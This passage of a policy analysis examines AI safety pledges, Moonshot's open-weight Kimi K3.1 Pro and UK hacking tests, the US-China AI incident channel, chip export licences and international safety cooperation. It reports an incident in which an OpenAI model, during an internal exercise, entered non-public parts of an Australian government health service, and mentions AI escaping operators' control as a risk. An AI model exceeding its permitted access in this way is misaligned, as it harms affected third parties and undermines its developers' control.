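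Moonshot's rule sets a kind of threshold, which the Chinese industry commitments lack, but the threshold rises as closed models become better at hacking. Moonshot can therefore release more dangerous weights over time without breaking its rule, whereas a fixed threshold of the Seoul type would eventually require it to stop releasing them. The rule also compares open models with closed ones, although only the developer of a closed model can block requests or suspend an account.

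Several governments had put pressure on Moonshot or its industry before the announcement. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The proposal was still open for public comment. No published account ties Moonshot's decision to foreign pressure, an offer of help or the July test, and the order of events alone does not establish a link. The Chinese draft appeared too late to explain the training changes by itself, though the company may have known earlier what its government was planning.

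In December AISI tested the released model on three new simulated company networks. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June 2026 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Martin (2026) gives the details in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the easiest network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest network. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks.

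The British results fit Moonshot's claim that it stayed a few months behind the closed frontier. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and the December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same. The results also show that this lag gives only modest assurance, since the model will attempt an attack for anyone who downloads it. The removal reduced the model's skill without making it refuse, and users could probably have undone any refusals.

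AISI could not check how much the removal achieved because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. Moonshot volunteered its comparison of the two versions, which is more informative than most of what the pledges require. A standards group could ask other developers for the same figures and have an evaluator both sides accept test both versions. It would also need to ask whether Moonshot would have published the weights without the filter. If not, the filter led Moonshot to release weights it would otherwise have held back, which is a case of risk compensation.

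### Signing what companies already do

Companies tend to sign promises they expect to keep, so compliance is a poor measure of a pledge's effect. Suppose six of ten developers already publish their test results. If those six sign a pledge to publish and the other four refuse, all the signers will comply and none of the other developers will publish, even though the pledge changed nothing. A pledge that half its signers break might have more effect, if it leads several of the other signers to start publishing.

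Changes around a deadline are better evidence of a commitment's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, though DeepMind published its framework only days before. The other nine companies in METR's count published theirs afterwards. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline, and xAI published a draft. The timing strongly suggests that the commitment made these companies produce a document by that date, though some might have written one later anyway. It doesn't show that they built or released any model differently.

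The Paris Call sets no such date. If its signers disclose more in 2027, the cause could equally be the EU's power to fine them, pressure from Washington or the fear of AI-assisted attacks. Adding a deadline would help researchers evaluate the declaration's effect and make it harder for signers to ignore.

Developers outside the agreements can still act voluntarily. Moonshot made a costly change to its training and published the results without signing the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call. A standards group that later offered Moonshot help in return for the same step would be rewarding something Moonshot had already done. The group would learn more by asking for something that no company beyond the reach of the group's home country has yet promised, such as access to an unreleased model or reports of incidents inside the company. No pledge so far shows what an outside developer would want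 in exchange.

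## The record of governments' offers to outside AI developers

Governments control several things an outside developer might want in exchange for openness, such as export licences for chips and warnings based on intelligence. By December 2026 they had offered many of these to outsiders, but hardly ever in return for a developer's promise to test its models or report its failures.

| Offer | From whom, to whom | What the recipient gets | What the giver asks for | Delivered |
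|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China, to each other | Alerts and exchanges about testing | The same from the other government | Talks in September 2026; channel agreed, but with no public rules |
| Chip licences for China | The United States, to approved Chinese buyers | Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip | No military use, and a 25% payment | Licences available, few orders |
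| Chip licences for the Gulf | The United States, to G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each | Security and reporting | Approved in November 2025 |
| Joint testing | AI safety institutes, to each other | Shared methods and results | A share of the work | Three exercises by July 2025 |
| UN capacity-building | Member states, to developing countries | Training and advice | No safety commitment | Resolutions and a scientific panel |
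| Chinese capacity-building | China, to developing countries | Training and free AI | No safety commitment | Training courses |

Only the chip licences came with conditions that the issuing government could enforce, and those conditions concern who may use the chips. The other offers require nothing from developers, so they aren't safety deals, though some could become part of one.

### What the United States and China agreed in September

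American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing two years later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of their meetings. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

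On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI at the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Given the Geneva meeting, "first" presumably means the first within the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel during the same weekend of meetings, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

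Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) quotes both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*:

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
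| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government kept "AI" in its English text. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American term in that sense could conclude that an accident with an ordinary hacking agent didn't qualify for the channel.

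The governments also described the agenda differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology. China's public summary listed neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Neither side promised to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

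Under this agreement, each government offers the other warnings and some knowledge about testing, and asks for the same in return. Developers make no commitments. Each government can pass on only what its own companies tell it, so a useful channel would need domestic reporting rules. If Moonshot or OpenAI had a serious internal accident and kept it quiet, its government would have nothing to report.

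### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody outside the two governments knew which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that the governments still had not publicly said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

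An accident in June 2026 shows why the definition is difficult. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The accident seems like the kind of event the channel is for, because an American system acted inside a foreign government's computers without its developer intending it. But Australia, the victim, is not part of the arrangement, and China had no direct stake.

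Suppose instead that the model had entered a Chinese power company's network. China's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. A quick American warning could prevent a dangerous response, but only if China believed it, and a real attacker would also claim it was an accident. The United States would have to send evidence that China could check, such as the model's activity logs, which would reveal a good deal about how OpenAI trains and tests its systems. An agreed list of what to send after an accident would therefore be more useful than a hotline.

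In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond. After opening a direct line in 1963, Washington and Moscow took eight years to reach such an understanding. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. A serious AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear detonation.

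A crisis line also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Trump and Xi also took up this problem in September, agreeing that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

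Incident alerts are a sensible place for rivals to start cooperating, because the sender doesn't have to let anyone into its laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could still hold it back.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". But he added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Undefined guardrails can't bind a developer, and neither government could easily accuse the other of ignoring them. China's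 early missile pledges caused years of argument even though they referred to written guidelines.

On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI, while Xi wanted both governments to work together on its security risks and keep people in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) draws the same contrast. Both positions are compatible with an incident channel, which involves no regulation, but they leave little room for common rules on testing before release.

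Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would restrain only armed forces and place no obligations on the companies that build the models, and nobody has published a way to check compliance.

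It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Accounts of the summit describe no separate session in which officials compared testing methods or settled the rules for alerts. A three-way meeting with President Putin on the same day produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

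### Chips for Chinese buyers

Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer a Chinese developer. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted them further. AsiaOne reported that the new limits also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Neither government is known to have discussed relaxing the limits in exchange for safety tests or disclosure.

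The United States allows some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's newest products, and in January the Commerce Department set the terms. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before export. Nvidia may send China at most half as much H200 computing power as it sells to American customers. Buyers must show adequate security procedures and may not put the chips to military use. The American government collects 25% of the value.

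A Chinese developer could meet all of these terms without testing its models for dangerous skills. The terms protect American military and commercial interests, so the sale is not a safety deal. The department already had to approve each buyer, and it could have made the sale a safety deal by asking for a published safety framework or a test by an evaluator both sides accept.

It is unclear whether Chinese developers would have agreed. Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, which Bessent thought were probably many years behind. If Beijing discourages purchases to protect its chip industry, a company may have to refuse an offer that would benefit it. The participation condition then applies to the Chinese government at least as much as to the developer. The limits on rented computing power could make a later offer more valuable by removing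 the main alternative, but they could also convince Beijing that it can't depend on American suppliers.

A bargain is harder to strike because the Treasury runs the AI dialogue while the Commerce Department issues chip licences. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing down their differences in November. A Chinese developer that shared test results through the dialogue might get nothing from the officials who license chips, as happened to Finland's Rauma-Repola.

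### Chips for the Gulf

The United States came closer to trading chips for openness in the Gulf. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each over several years. A government could have doubled its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, and companies could have applied for larger amounts if they met security standards. The rule would have made chip access a standing offer with published terms. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, and negotiated with individual countries instead.

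Later that week Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for an enormous AI campus there. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the country's leading AI company. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to align its security rules more closely with those of the United States, including rules to prevent the chips from being diverted.

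Actual approvals were slower and smaller. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. For G42 this was about a third of its annual share under the reported agreement. The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said it would monitor compliance. It did not publish the detailed terms, and its announcement did not mention tests of any models the companies might train.

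Microsoft has also imported chips to the Emirates. It reported in November 2025 that it had accumulated computing power there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. These deliveries show that the US government will allow large amounts of computing power in the region under safeguards, but they went to an American company's own data centres, so they are not evidence of what it would give an outside developer.

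To get access to American technology, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese hardware. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, with a binding agreement on security and responsible AI development that the US and UAE governments backed. Of the arrangements on record, this comes closest to a full safety deal because it combined help, conditions and assurances about conduct. But the American demand that most changed G42's behaviour was to choose the United States over China.

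G42 also separately signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 and published its safety framework in February 2025, nine months before its chip approval. Humain, which had not signed, received the same number of chips. The size of the approvals is therefore no evidence that the department rewarded G42's greater openness about safety.

The Gulf approvals would be fairly easy to turn into safety deals. The companies already report to the Commerce Department, which would only need to require that they also report serious AI incidents and test results. The department could also withhold future approvals, as it could with Finland, whose licensing privileges it granted one at a time. The main difficulty is that the US government also wants Gulf investment, sales for Nvidia and Gulf states that keep their distance from China, all of which are reasons to approve the next shipment even if a safety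 report is late.

### Joint testing among safety institutes

In November 2024, public bodies from ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil were not members. China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

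The institutes share test methods, expert time and the work of testing. In their first exercise, they ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. The second tested models in several languages, including Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The third, finished in July 2025, tested agents. This cooperation has produced methods that outsiders can read.

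The network of institutes offers an outside developer very little directly. Only governments can join, and the institutes could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. A company in Kenya can at least reach the network through its government, while one in Brazil or China would have to rely on published methods. None of the testing exercises was a safety deal, because none required a developer to disclose anything in exchange for the institutes' expertise.

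The network could supply the technical assistance in such a deal, because its engineers have unpublished tests and it has a reason to see more models. The main obstacle is its membership, since American officials would probably resist admitting a Chinese body to exercises that involve hacking or biological weapons. A neutral member such as Singapore might run the less sensitive tests with a Chinese partner and give both sides the results. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" may make it easier to work with governments that dislike the word, though the change had more to do with politics among the members than with any plan to admit China.

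### Training from the United Nations and China

Many countries have no company that could build a frontier model, so the help they want is training for officials, access to computing power and models that work in their languages. The UN General Assembly backed such help in July 2024 in a resolution that China proposed and the United States supported. In 2025 it created an annual dialogue among governments and a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity.

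These arrangements require no safety commitment from developers. They are meant to spread the benefits of AI, and a condition on disclosure would make little sense for a ministry that is learning to buy chatbots. They may still make later deals easier, because a regulator that understands test results can use what a developer discloses. But the American government has distanced itself from the UN's role in governing AI, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the scientific panel.

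Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked in September whether China's dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for global AI governance. He said that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the dialogue an important pathway towards AI "for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

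China also promised, in September 2024, to hold ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and it has held courses in Shanghai and Beijing. China and Zambia lead a group of countries at the UN that promotes this work. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The offer of free AI that Stan described is a larger version of the same policy. None of these offers depends on a recipient's safety practices, so they count as unconditional aid.

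The United States also competes for these customers. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. Buyers have to respect American export controls, but the order did not require them to disclose how they test what they build.

This competition weakens any group that wants to attach safety conditions to its help. Suppose a developer in Indonesia could get computing power and engineering advice from a standards group if it reported its incidents, or a Chinese model for free and without conditions. The group's offer would have to be better by enough to outweigh the burden of reporting. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem before they agreed on common export rules. The developer could also download the Chinese model without anyone's permission and then ask the group for help.

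### Who belongs inside

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed global AI standards led by the United States. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the company also called on governments worldwide and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats. A foreign developer could follow the standards but would have little say in them, an example of adherence without membership. The neutral states accepted that position under CoCom because they needed American goods. The proposal suits OpenAI, which would find it easier to follow rules its own government helped write. But American leadership also has a practical advantage, since many of the leading developers and most of the chip designs are American.

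The Paris Call started in November with a different group, which had nine governments by the Dutch count and included neither of the two leading AI powers. Its members have less to offer than the United States, because they can't grant or refuse licences for most American chips, but a government that distrusts Washington may find them easier to deal with. "Chips for Peace" proposes combining the two ideas in a US-led coalition.

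China objects to dividing countries into camps. On 16 November its foreign ministry called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Nearly every state would belong to a UN system, so hardly any developer would be an outsider because of its nationality. But a body with almost universal membership has no members-only benefits to withhold from those who ignore its rules, and its members would first have to agree on those rules.

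OpenAI's plan would probably work best for developers in countries friendly to the United States, and the Paris accord would probably work best for those that want good relations with both the United States and China. Neither offers a convincing way to bring in DeepSeek or Moonshot. Both companies would need Beijing's consent, and Beijing has little reason to let them accept standards from a group in which it has no vote.

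### Whether cooperation would feed a rival

Opponents of sharing with China cite the rivalry between the two countries. Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Opponents also argue that China will take what it can from any contact. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an "industrial" scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent argued in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, help that makes a Chinese developer more capable weakens that defence, even if the developer promises to be careful.

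Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more mixed position. When he announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". He also argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation between the two countries.

Supporters of cooperation reply that some safety help, such as incident alerts, adds little capability, and nobody in the dialogue is known to have proposed sharing a training method. They can also question how much protection the lead gives, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a restricted American model from June in the British hacking tests.

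The case against exclusion is that unsafe AI can cause harm across borders. If a Chinese developer releases a model that helps terrorists or escapes its operators' control, Americans may suffer as much as anyone, and a developer cut off from foreign safety expertise is more likely to make that mistake. Some analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI threatens both the United States and China, though they disagreed about how likely it is. Xi has similarly asked the two countries to guard together against misuse. China would also gain from an end to its isolation, so its support for cooperation is partly self-interested.

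Advocates of exclusion can fairly reply that Chinese developers can already read most published safety research, and that Moonshot removed hacking data from its training without a foreign offer. They can also argue that help won't make developers do more if they are unwilling, while restrictions on chips at least delay their most dangerous models. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

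Each government also suspects that the other gains from safety warnings. Trump called fears of existential danger from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A standards group that offered safety help would therefore have to explain what it gained from the deal. An openly self-interested reason, such as wanting to know about accidents that might spread, would probably be more believable than a generous one.

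The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments concern different kinds of help. The risk of helping a rival advance is the stronger argument for chips and training methods, and the danger of leaving its AI unsafe is the stronger one for alerts and testing protocols. The American government roughly followed this distinction in November, when it tightened chip limits and kept the incident channel in the same week. The policy is consistent, but it leaves the government little to offer in exchange for transparency. Chinese developers already get some of the low-risk help from publications, and the government is withholding the computing power that might persuade them to open their unreleased models to inspection.
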